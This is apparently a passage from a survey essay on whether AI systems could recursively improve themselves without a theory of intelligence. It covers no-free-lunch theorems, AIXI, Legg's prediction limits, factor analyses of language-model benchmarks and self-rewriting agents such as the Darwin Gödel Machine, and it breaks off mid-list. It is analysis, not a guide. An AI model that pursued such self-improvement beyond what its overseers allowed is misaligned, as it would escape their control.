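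Chollet thought that a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. It would have built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and eyes on a moving head, so it might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. A very clever person born 10,000 years ago would not have learned to read, and would have met few of the problems that clever people work on now. Chollet inferred that improving a brain while leaving everything around it alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

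He also said there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorems, which concern performance averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied, using coin flips as an example, that some problem-solvers are more general than others across the kinds of problems that actually come up.

Imagine three ways of predicting a coin that may not be fair:

- A fixed rule gives heads a 73% chance on every flip. This is perfect for one particular coin and bad for most others.
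- Laplace's rule of succession takes the number of heads so far plus one, and divides it by the number of flips so far plus two. Before any flips it gives heads a chance of one half, and after four heads in a row it gives five sixths. If 73 of the first 100 flips are heads, it gives 74/102, or about 72.5%. It soon does nearly as well as the fixed rule on that rule's favourite coin, and it can learn any other coin too.
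- A person can notice patterns. If the flips go heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule will settle on a one-third chance of heads every time. The person will soon predict each flip with near certainty.

Each predictor works well on a wider range of coins than the simpler one before it, and does almost as well on the coins that the simpler one predicts well. We can see this without a complete theory of prediction.

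Octopuses are harder to rank than coin-predictors, because they can do things that people can't, such as changing the colour of their skin to match a reef. Yudkowsky answers that people, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, which is nothing like the places where they evolved. He also expects that people could learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot from a control panel, as they have learned to fly aeroplanes.

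He thinks the feral children prove less than Chollet supposed. Nearly all children throughout human history have grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure to build in anything a child would reliably pick up from adults. This doesn't show how much children get from their surroundings, or whether an engineer could supply it in some other way.

Chollet also argued that if intelligence were what mattered, people with extraordinary IQs would have extraordinary power over the world, and they mostly don't. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains are nearly the same size and share a design, so the differences between people are a poor guide to what a very different mind could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that doesn't show that no primate could. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in three days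 by playing against itself and became far better than players who had centuries of human experience to learn from.

Yudkowsky asked why anyone should think that learning Go differs sharply from learning to do science. One possible difference is feedback, since a Go program always gets the result of a game, while a scientist often has to wait for an experiment.

Yudkowsky was also too quick to dismiss Chollet's claim that human problem-solving depends mostly on civilisation rather than on individual brains. He cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the world's best player at the time, beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online, as evidence that human brains don't combine very efficiently. But a chess team has to agree on a single move each turn, while scientists can work on thousands of questions at once and keep whatever turns out to be right.

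Still, a better brain makes a difference even when the culture stays the same. Several families have raised chimpanzees at home like children, and none of those chimpanzees learned algebra. Culture seems necessary but not sufficient for human achievement. Modern AI systems also get a good deal of culture from their training text, so they are in a very different position from Chollet's clever person of 10,000 years ago, who had nothing to read.

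In 2019, Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. He still described human intelligence as general only in a limited sense, which is much easier to defend than the claim that there is no general intelligence.

### Abilities that rise together

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, complained that technical people graph intelligence as a line from a small animal to a genius, as if it were like loudness in decibels. This makes it very easy to imagine turning up the volume. In the version of the essay on his own site, Kelly (2017) says that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

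Even if intelligence is not one thing, an AI system that was better than people at every kind of thinking would be smarter than they are. In the same way, a suitcase that is longer, wider and deeper than another is bigger. The comparison only gets awkward when one suitcase is longer and the other is deeper.

Kelly also denies that anyone can expand intelligence without limit. He may well be right, since some problems are probably too hard for any computer to solve efficiently. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025), an essay from an investment firm, gives the example of finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list. No known program is guaranteed to do this quickly for every long list. But very good routes are enough for delivery companies, and a limit of this kind could be far above human ability.

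Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a fuller reply to views like Kelly's in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He treats "intelligence" as shorthand for many abilities that tend to go together, and compares it with strength. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and squeezing things. It doesn't require Tyson to have more of some pure essence of strength. In the same way, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, though it may be pointless to ask whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

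The shorthand works only if people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between people's verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. (A correlation of 1 would mean that either score perfectly predicts the other, and 0 would mean that it gives no help.) That looks impressive next to the correlation of 0.76 between the grip strengths of people's two hands, since gripping with either hand is practically the same task.

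Alexander then imagines a box of steroids with a tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger, so strength can lead to more strength, even though "strength" is only a loose bundle of abilities. He thinks intelligence can work the same way and already has. People became clever enough to invent writing, which let them teach one another more. An AI system that became good enough at designing computer chips could help make a larger and more capable AI system.

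Alexander claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, and he shows that it is. Chalmers also has a way to avoid treating intelligence as a single quantity. Whether an explosion would make AI far better than people at most things depends partly on whether machines' abilities rise together, and Alexander's figures are mostly about people.

Abilities that are correlated in people need not be correlated in machines. Someone who plays chess extremely well is usually clever in other ways. Alexander notes that Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. The chess program Stockfish plays much better than Kasparov ever did, but it can't do anything else. A person's abilities all depend on the same brain, childhood and health, whereas engineers can choose which abilities to build into a machine.

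### Looking for a general factor

Psychologists can measure how strongly abilities are correlated by giving many people a set of tests and looking for the single score that accounts for the most variation in the results. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence, *g*, to explain it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) writes that *g* usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

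A general factor in test scores doesn't prove that the mind has a general ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests would also correlate if they drew on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose a mind has 100 small, independent skills, and each test uses 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tests, a single general score would account for about 55% of the variation. This is well within the human range, even though the imaginary mind has no general ability.

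If all of a mind's abilities have a common cause, strengthening that cause will improve all of them. In Thomson's kind of mind, someone has to improve the 100 skills one at a time, though each improvement would still help a little on about half the tests.

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI systems by treating each model like a person taking the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) contains one of the larger recent analyses. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews several earlier ones.

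| Study | Models | Tests | Variation that the largest factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues (2024) | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All four figures are above the usual human range, but the researchers used slightly different methods, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors instead of one, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), a single factor fits the scores, but some tests are still linked by their content. For example, scores on a broad exam and a set of school maths problems have more in common than the general factor explains,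 probably because the exam includes some maths.

There are several ordinary explanations for such a strong general factor. One is that later models are better than early ones at everything. Krakauer corrected for this by measuring how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. The general factor then explained 77% of the variation instead of 90%, so time accounts for some of the pattern but not most of it. The models also learned from much the same internet text, and their developers aim to do well on the same well-known tests. Another explanation is that the tests may be too alike. The 156-model analysis draws that conclusion and uses it to argue for a new set of tests.

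Kearns thinks that the general factor is largely a stand-in for the size of the model. Bigger networks do better on most tests, and people have no equivalent of this setting. When he built a statistical model that accounted for size first, the dominant factor disappeared and the model fitted the data better. But parameter count can't be the whole explanation. Ilić and Gignac found that it accounted for only 25% of the variation in their general factor. A small recent model can beat a much larger old one because developers have learned to train models better.

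Krakauer argues that the general factor is now breaking up. In his analysis of four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. But he acknowledges that the later figure comes from just four models. With four models and four tests, even random scores would on average produce a largest factor that explained at least half of the variation. When he instead pooled the models, adding them one by one in order of release, the general factor's share stayed above 90%.

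Krakauer also looked at what remained of the scores after removing the general factor. Competition maths then correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming, while the correlations between the two groups were mostly negative. He takes this as a sign of underlying specialisation. Some of the negative correlation is automatic, though, because all five tests count almost equally towards the general factor. The remainders of a model's five scores must therefore add up to roughly zero, so a model that is better than expected on one test must be worse than expected on another. If the remainders were about equally large on every test, their average correlation would be about −0.25 even without specialisation, and he found −0.24. The way the tests pair up could still reflect real specialisation.

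If Kearns is right about size, pluralists can say that the general factor isn't evidence of one universal process. But size would then be a common cause that developers can control. They could make a network bigger, train it on more data and expect it to improve at most things at once, without a theory of why. This would help less in a software-only explosion, where most of the gains would have to come from better methods because bigger models need more hardware. The factor studies don't separate better methods from bigger models well enough to show whether a better training method improves every ability together. But even a method that improved only programming could speed up the next round of AI research, because much of that research consists of writing and running programs.

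## What mathematics says about a single theory of intelligence

Factor analysis can describe only systems that someone has built and tested, but mathematicians can prove theorems about every possible system. People on both sides of the argument about self-improvement cite these theorems. Several of them concern the average over all problems or the worst possible problem, so it matters a great deal whether AI research resembles that average or that worst case.

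### Searching a world without patterns

Chollet appealed to the "no free lunch" theorems when he denied that general intelligence exists. The best-known version is in Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), which considers the search for a good value among a finite number of places. A problem assigns a value to every place. A search method is a rule that uses the places already visited, and the values found there, to pick a new place to visit. Wolpert and Macready proved that all search methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, if each problem counts the same. This holds for any score that depends only on the values the methods find.

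The smallest interesting case has two places, a and b, each of which holds a 0 or a 1. That makes four possible problems:

| Value at a | Value at b | Looking at a first finds a 1 | Looking at b first finds a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

Each method succeeds in two cases out of four. If the problem with a 1 only at b never comes up, looking at a first succeeds in two of the three remaining cases, and looking at b first succeeds in only one.

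The theorem holds for larger problems because, when all of them count equally, the values a searcher has seen are no evidence about the values it hasn't seen. For every problem with a high value at the next place, there is another that matches everything seen so far and has a low value there. So a method that always moves towards higher values will find the highest one no faster, on average, than a method that always moves towards lower values.

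But the average problem is very different from the problems people face. If a problem assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of 1,000 places, there are 2^1000 possible problems, but fewer than 2^901 computer programs of 900 bits or less. So fewer than one problem in 2^99 can be described by a program at least 10% shorter than a plain list of its values. Nearly all the rest are random noise, which nobody is good at predicting.

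In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) stresses that he weights all problems equally as a mathematical tool, not as a claim that they are equally likely. How well a method does in practice depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact conditions under which all methods still perform equally well on average, for any distribution of problems, and concludes that we can't expect those conditions to hold. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), there are no such theorems for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

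Still, you can know that the world has patterns without knowing which method suits them. If the missing problem had been the one with a 1 only at a, looking at b first would have done better. In 2013, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter used a preference for simple explanations to argue against the theorems. Wolpert replies that they just assumed simple problems are more likely. That assumption is consistent with the theorems, which rule out an advantage for one method only when nobody assumes anything about the problems.

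His most striking example is the usual way of choosing between learning programs, which is to test each one on data it hasn't seen and keep the best. Keeping the worst would work just as well on average over all possible worlds. AI developers rely on this kind of test whenever they keep a change because it raised a score, so the theorems apply to self-improvement. No proof guarantees that a change that did well on past tests will help in the future.

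Human engineers have no such guarantee either, and they have been improving aeroplanes for more than a century. Both they and AI systems need the world to be regular enough for past tests to predict future performance. Assuming this regularity doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

### The best possible agent

If we assume that simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones, we can define the best agent for someone who doesn't know which world they are in. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, begin with an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn it into a formula:

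Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given what the agent has done.
- Σ (sigma) means that we add up the results for all the environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
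- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on some fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.
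- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

One environment might be a game in which somebody tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. A smarter agent would count the heads, notice if the coins were biased, and change its guess.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests reward people for using it. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but anyone who wrote 58 would lose a mark. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in many environments but rejects the definition's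 use of Occam's razor.

On this measure the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because it is useless outside chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked in the past would score higher.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At each step, it considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It then works out how each environment might respond to each course of action and takes the action with the highest expected reward. This definition of ideal behaviour is exact and completely general, and it fits in a few lines.

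No computer can run AIXI, because it depends on the complexities K, and no program can compute K in every case. If one could, a short program could go through all the strings of 0s and 1s in order, find the first with a complexity of more than a million bits, and print it. That program might be only a few thousand bits long. But it would also be a description of the string, so the string's complexity would be at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction. Legg and Hutter add that even if someone knew K, calculating the expected rewards exactly would take far too much computation.

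Their measure has the same defect. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that a computer can only get closer and closer to an agent's true score, so turning the measure into a practical test isn't straightforward.

An ordinary computer program can in principle score almost as well as AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with a lookup table that stores what AIXI would do in its first thousand or million steps. If rewards in the distant future count for little, what the program does after that hardly affects its score. But the proof doesn't show how to find the table's entries, so AIXI sets an exact standard without showing how to build a program that comes close to it.

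### Which computer counts as the reference

Leike and Hutter also found a problem that would remain even if somebody could compute AIXI. The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another.

The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction in the long run. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes each complexity by at most that program's length. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that the choice affects predictions only for short sequences.

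More data may not help an agent that has to act, because what it sees depends on what it does. Leike and Hutter exploit this with what they call a dogmatic prior. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, they describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives it another reward once it does anything else. Most reference machines would give this environment a tiny weight, but Leike and Hutter construct one that gives it an enormous weight. An AIXI based on that machine will keep doing nothing as long as doing nothing brings even a little reward. Because it never tries anything else, it never learns that acting would not end its rewards.

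In the same way, Leike and Hutter can make an AIXI stick to a terrible policy, so that it scores close to the minimum when someone measures its intelligence with a different machine. Conversely, every agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of machine.

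A small example shows how different weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments:

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Agent A is more intelligent with one set of weights, and Agent B is more intelligent with the other.

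One remedy is to require a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". We could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Lattimore designed an agent that eventually does about as well as its situation allows, whichever reference machine it uses. However, it has to try things it has good reason to think are extremely harmful or dangerous, and it may end up in a situation where it can achieve very little.

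Pluralists can fairly cite this result, since it shows that a supposedly universal measure depends on someone's choice. The result is much less of an obstacle to self-improvement, which only requires comparing how well systems do AI research. A laboratory can give most of the weight to environments with code to debug and experiments to run, without deciding which computer is natural.

### Simple predictors and the sequences that defeat them

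No computer can run AIXI, which leaves open whether a computable theory could be nearly as general and compact. Shane Legg had already argued that none could, at least for prediction. His theorems are the strongest formal support for the no-theory premise.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies programs that read the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. The test is lenient, since a predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The paper considers only sequences that some program can generate, and defines a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest program that generates it.

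Some very simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, even if the first billion digits are random. But for every predictor, Legg constructs a sequence that it gets wrong every time. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the previous digits.

For example, take a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last digit it saw. The defeating sequence must start with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and then it guesses 0, so the next digit is 1. The result is 101010..., a sequence that a child could continue but this predictor can never learn.

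The defeating sequence is never much more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each prediction. Legg's main theorem follows from this. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. The sequence that defeats it must then have a complexity of more than n bits. Since that sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, the predictor's complexity must be about n bits or more.

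A predictor that could learn every sequence generated by a program of up to a million bits would therefore need to be roughly a million bits long itself. Legg proves that such predictors exist and needn't be much longer than that. However, his method for constructing them requires knowing how many programs of up to n bits go on producing digits forever, and there is no general way to calculate that number. He also proves that for some individual sequences generated by programs of about n bits, no predictor shorter than n bits can learn the sequence, so the difficulty doesn't come only from having to learn many sequences.

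His last theorem concerns any consistent system of mathematical axioms that can express the statement that a predictor learns every sequence of up to n bits. Once n is large enough, nobody can prove this statement in the system about any predictor, although it is true of some. If there were such a proof, a short program could list all the proofs in the system until it reached this one, and then print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but the main theorem implies that the predictor has no short description. Legg estimates that the limit would be around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of plain text.

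Legg concludes that there are no elegant and highly general theories of prediction that could become working programs. He extends this conclusion to agents that learn from rewards, because agents have to predict the results of their actions. This is very close to the stronger no-theory premise, that there is no theory to find. Unlike most arguments for that premise, Legg's covers anything people or machines might discover in future.

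But the sequences that make the theorem true are very strange, as Legg shows. One short predictor can learn every sequence that some program can generate fast enough to produce the nth digit within 2^n steps, except perhaps for some early digits. This limit is extremely loose. For the 300th digit, it allows about 2 × 10^90 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The predictor runs all the programs up to a certain length for a limited time and copies the first one that matches the digits so far.

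The sequences that require a complex predictor must therefore exceed this limit repeatedly, which makes them practically impossible to compute. The weather and experimental results are not among those sequences if they come from processes that a computer could simulate within the limit.

The short predictor is useless in practice, though, because to guess the 301st digit it would have to run about 2^301 programs for up to 2^301 steps each. Sceptics could reasonably say that nobody can build anything from a theory like that. But they would then need a different theorem, one showing that no predictor can be compact, fast and good at the problems that come up in practice.

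Legg notes that his argument still works when complexity includes computing time, because reversing a predicted digit takes almost no time. So even a fast predictor will fail on some sequence that a computer can generate at a similar speed. But to generate it, the computer has to run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. A skilled poker player may do something similar to an opponent, but a protein or a bug in a training program doesn't work out what a predictor expects and then do the opposite.

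Encryption is a more realistic example. A short program can quickly produce digits that nobody knows how to predict in a reasonable time without the key. But human researchers have improved AI without being able to predict such digits.

The theorem also applies to the finished predictor, not to the program that trains it. A short training program can produce a network containing billions of numbers, because much of the information in the network comes from the training data. A machine that received no outside information could never write a predictor much more complex than itself, because we could describe the predictor by describing the machine and specifying which of its outputs we meant. By Legg's standard, such a machine could not improve without limit. Actual AI systems take in text, measurements and experimental results, so they don't face this limit, though nobody has shown that such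 data would help with Legg's hardest sequences.

Since powerful predictors are too complex to analyse, Legg thinks that developing very general ones must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". His paper therefore supports the sceptics' no-theory premise, but not their necessity premise, that improvement has to stop without a theory. His theorem about proofs would be a more serious obstacle to a Gödel machine, a proposed AI system that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help.

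### A machine that designs another machine

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Samuel Alexander, 2019) proposes a measure of intelligence under which a machine apparently cannot design a more intelligent machine by itself.

Samuel Alexander considers only what agents know, not what they do. He imagines cutting off all of an AI system's sensory input and telling it to do nothing but state truths in a certain mathematical language forever. He then measures its intelligence by the infinite numbers it can name.

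These numbers, called ordinals, extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω (omega), followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω, and there are always more. Samuel Alexander uses computer programs as names for ordinals. A program that prints nothing is a name for 0. A program that prints names of ordinals is a name for the smallest ordinal bigger than all of those ordinals. So a program that prints a name for 0 is a name for 1, and a program that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever is a name for ω.

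Naming larger ordinals takes ingenuity, because you repeatedly have to spot the pattern in the names so far and go beyond it. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal whose name it knows to be genuine.

Suppose agent A knows the code of agent B and knows that B never states a mathematical falsehood. A can write a program that runs B and prints every name that B ever declares genuine. Since A knows that B is truthful, it knows that all these names are genuine. It therefore knows that its own program is also a genuine name, for an ordinal bigger than any that B can name, so A is more intelligent than B.

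Samuel Alexander argues that a machine that designs another would presumably know the new machine's code and would have made sure that it doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods. If so, the new machine must be less intelligent than its designer, and an intelligence explosion can't begin.

He also has an argument that doesn't depend on how we measure intelligence. Every descending series of ordinals ends, so there can't be an endless series of machines in which each knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. But the series can contain any finite number of machines, and the argument doesn't imply that the later ones are worse.

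The claim that each machine must be less intelligent than its designer depends almost entirely on Samuel Alexander's definition of intelligence. The designer counts as more intelligent because it can run the new machine's code and then go one step further, and the definition sets no time limit for this. Stockfish's programmers know its code, so with unlimited time and paper they could work out by hand every move it would make. A measure that ignored time would therefore rate them at least as good at chess as Stockfish, even though they would lose to it in a real game. Similarly, a machine that could do a thousand years of its designer's work in an afternoon would be an enormous advance in AI research, but it might not count as an improvement by Alexander's measure.

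It is also very hard for a designer to know that its product is truthful. Developers have a complete copy of a language model's code and parameters, but they can't be sure that every mathematical statement it would make is true, and it will probably make some false ones. The theorem doesn't apply to a designer who merely expects a new system to be right nearly all the time. It therefore places no limit on developers who build systems they don't fully understand, although the necessity premise implies that these developers should get stuck.

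A new machine could also learn things that its designer doesn't know. Samuel Alexander replies that we could tell the designer everything the machine had observed, and the designer would then be the more intelligent of the two again. But that compares the machine with a better-informed designer, so it doesn't show that the original designer was more intelligent than the machine is now.

Samuel Alexander thinks his argument seems to disprove the possibility of an intelligence explosion, or at least severely limit it. But he doesn't rule one out entirely, and describes a way around his result. Two machines could each write part of a third machine's code and keep that part secret from the other. Since neither would know all the code, the third machine could be more intelligent than both. If the two machines can avoid the limit just by not reading each other's work, it probably isn't a real limit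 on their abilities.

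## Whether a system can be improved without a theory of how it works

Samuel Alexander's result applies to designers who know that their machines are truthful. Most designers have had to rely on empirical search, which means trying changes, measuring the results and keeping what works without explaining why it works. If the necessity premise is true, empirical search should stop working before it produces a long series of improvements to general intelligence.

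### Maize, steam engines and bombs

In 1896, researchers at the University of Illinois began breeding maize for higher oil content. Each year they measured the oil in the kernels and planted seed from the ears that had the most. Biologists did not rediscover Mendel's laws of heredity until 1900 or work out the structure of DNA until 1953. After a hundred generations, the oil content had risen from less than 5% to about 20%.

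Steam engines also improved before anyone had a theory of them. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, but Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics only in 1824. From 1811, a monthly report on Cornwall's mines listed how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. Engineers could see whose engines did best and copy them, and the average engine became about three times as efficient over roughly the next thirty years. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of aeroplanes, which people developed by trial and error and by borrowing from nature. The results helped motivate the theory of aerodynamics, which then led to better aeroplanes.

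The engineers who improved the steam engine understood some of how it worked. James Watt realised that Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam reheating a cylinder it had just cooled, so he added a separate condenser. His insight explained one fault in one kind of engine. Empirical search usually produces many small explanations like this, and anyone who claims that AI self-improvement needs a general theory of intelligence has to argue that they are not enough.

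Natural selection is the most relevant case because it improved general intelligence itself. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years without anyone understanding how they worked. That timescale is a reason to expect search without a theory to be slow, but the strong form of the necessity premise implies that such search stops producing improvements.

Nuclear weapons are probably the best example of a technology that required theory. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small lump of uranium, most of the neutrons escape, so each split causes less than one more on average and the reaction dies out. In a large enough lump of the right kind of uranium, the number of splits can keep doubling, and eighty doublings turn one split into about 10^24. But a lump that is slightly too small does nothing that a tinkerer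 would notice, and in 1945 producing the material for a single attempt took a vast industrial effort. Physicists needed theory to know that an explosion was possible. Their calculations and laboratory measurements were so good that the United States dropped its first uranium bomb without having tested one.

People seem to need a theory when small steps towards the goal bring no measurable gain, or when they can't risk many failures. In breeding maize for oil, a little more oil is a small improvement, and a breeder loses almost nothing by discarding a bad ear. A sceptic could argue that general intelligence is more like the atomic bomb, and that at some point small changes will stop helping.

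### Improving neural networks by measurement

So far, developers have improved neural networks largely without a theory of how they work. They train a network by measuring its errors and adjusting its numbers, and they improve the training method in much the same way. To test an idea for a better method, a developer can train two small networks that are identical except for that idea. The developer then compares their loss, which measures how badly each network predicts text that wasn't in its training data, and keeps the idea if it lowered the loss. Simon and colleagues write that developers found most of their methods by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work.

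Developers can't afford to try every idea on the largest networks. They get around this partly with scaling laws, which are power laws relating a network's loss to its size, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. Developers can fit such a curve to a few small networks and predict how well a large one will do before paying to train it. For example, if the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computing power, then ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Another factor of ten cuts the remaining loss by 11%. Halving the original loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power.

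Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law, and nobody can reliably predict the exponent for realistic networks and data. Some researchers think it reflects patterns in the data, while others think the network's design and the training method matter too. Simon and colleagues take the regularity as a strong sign that somebody will find a simple explanation.

A scaling law doesn't identify better methods either. It predicts how the loss will change as networks within one family of designs get more parameters, data or compute. A new design may have a different curve, which someone has to measure. Predicting the loss is also not the same as predicting what the network will be able to do.

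Simon and colleagues think a theory of how networks change during training is beginning to emerge. They call it "learning mechanics" because they hope it will describe those changes the way mechanics describes how objects move.

Training moves a network downhill on a landscape whose height is the loss. The length of each step depends on a setting called the learning rate, η (eta). In the simplest kind of valley, the loss is ½sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and s is how sharply the valley curves. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηs, so the network gets closer to the bottom only if s is less than 2/η. If η is 0.1, that limit is 20. When s is 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so each step overshoots to the other side of the valley but halves the network's distance from the bottom. When s is 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and each step takes the network further away.

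Researchers measured the sharpness of real networks trained on all their data at every step. It rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, instead of rising further and making training fail. Theorists have since explained that it stops rising because swinging from side to side across the valley pushes the network towards flatter ground. They can't yet explain why the sharpness of realistic networks rises to begin with.

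This theory is exact and successful, but it came long after the training method worked. Other results already save developers time. One lets them calculate how the learning rate should change as a network gets bigger, so they can find good settings on a small network and transfer them to a large one. Theory reduces the amount of empirical search here, just as aerodynamics reduced the number of bad designs that aeroplane engineers had to build.

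Even a finished learning mechanics would not be a single general theory of intelligence. Simon and colleagues want to predict broad statistics of the training process and say that a theory should not aim to describe everything. They place a model's abilities and goals under the "psychology" of models, which they consider the level of study furthest from theirs.

### Proving that a change helps, or testing it

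The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 and named after the logician Kurt Gödel, does not rely on trial and error at all. It works like this:

1. Its builders give it a goal, along with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its surroundings.
2. While one part of the program works on the goal, another part searches through the proofs that follow from the axioms.
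3. If it finds a proof that some rewrite of its code would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, it makes the rewrite.

The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. People still have to supply the original goal and axioms.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that nobody can prove in practice that a change to a realistic AI system will help. For instance, a tool for running tests would presumably help a programming assistant, but the effect depends on the task and on what the assistant's language model learned in training, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the assistant in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive the effect. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a workable Gödel machine was out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived, and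 developers of later systems replaced the proofs with tests.

If the necessity premise were true, self-improvement would have to work much like a Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Yet even a Gödel machine needs only proofs about particular changes to itself, which is less than a general theory of intelligence.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the self-rewriting and drops the proofs. It improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. Since each agent is itself made of code, it can edit itself. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. Each round then goes as follows:

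1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and those with few working offspring.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's test results and suggests a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough it faces 50 more, and the strongest agents face 200 in total.
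5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

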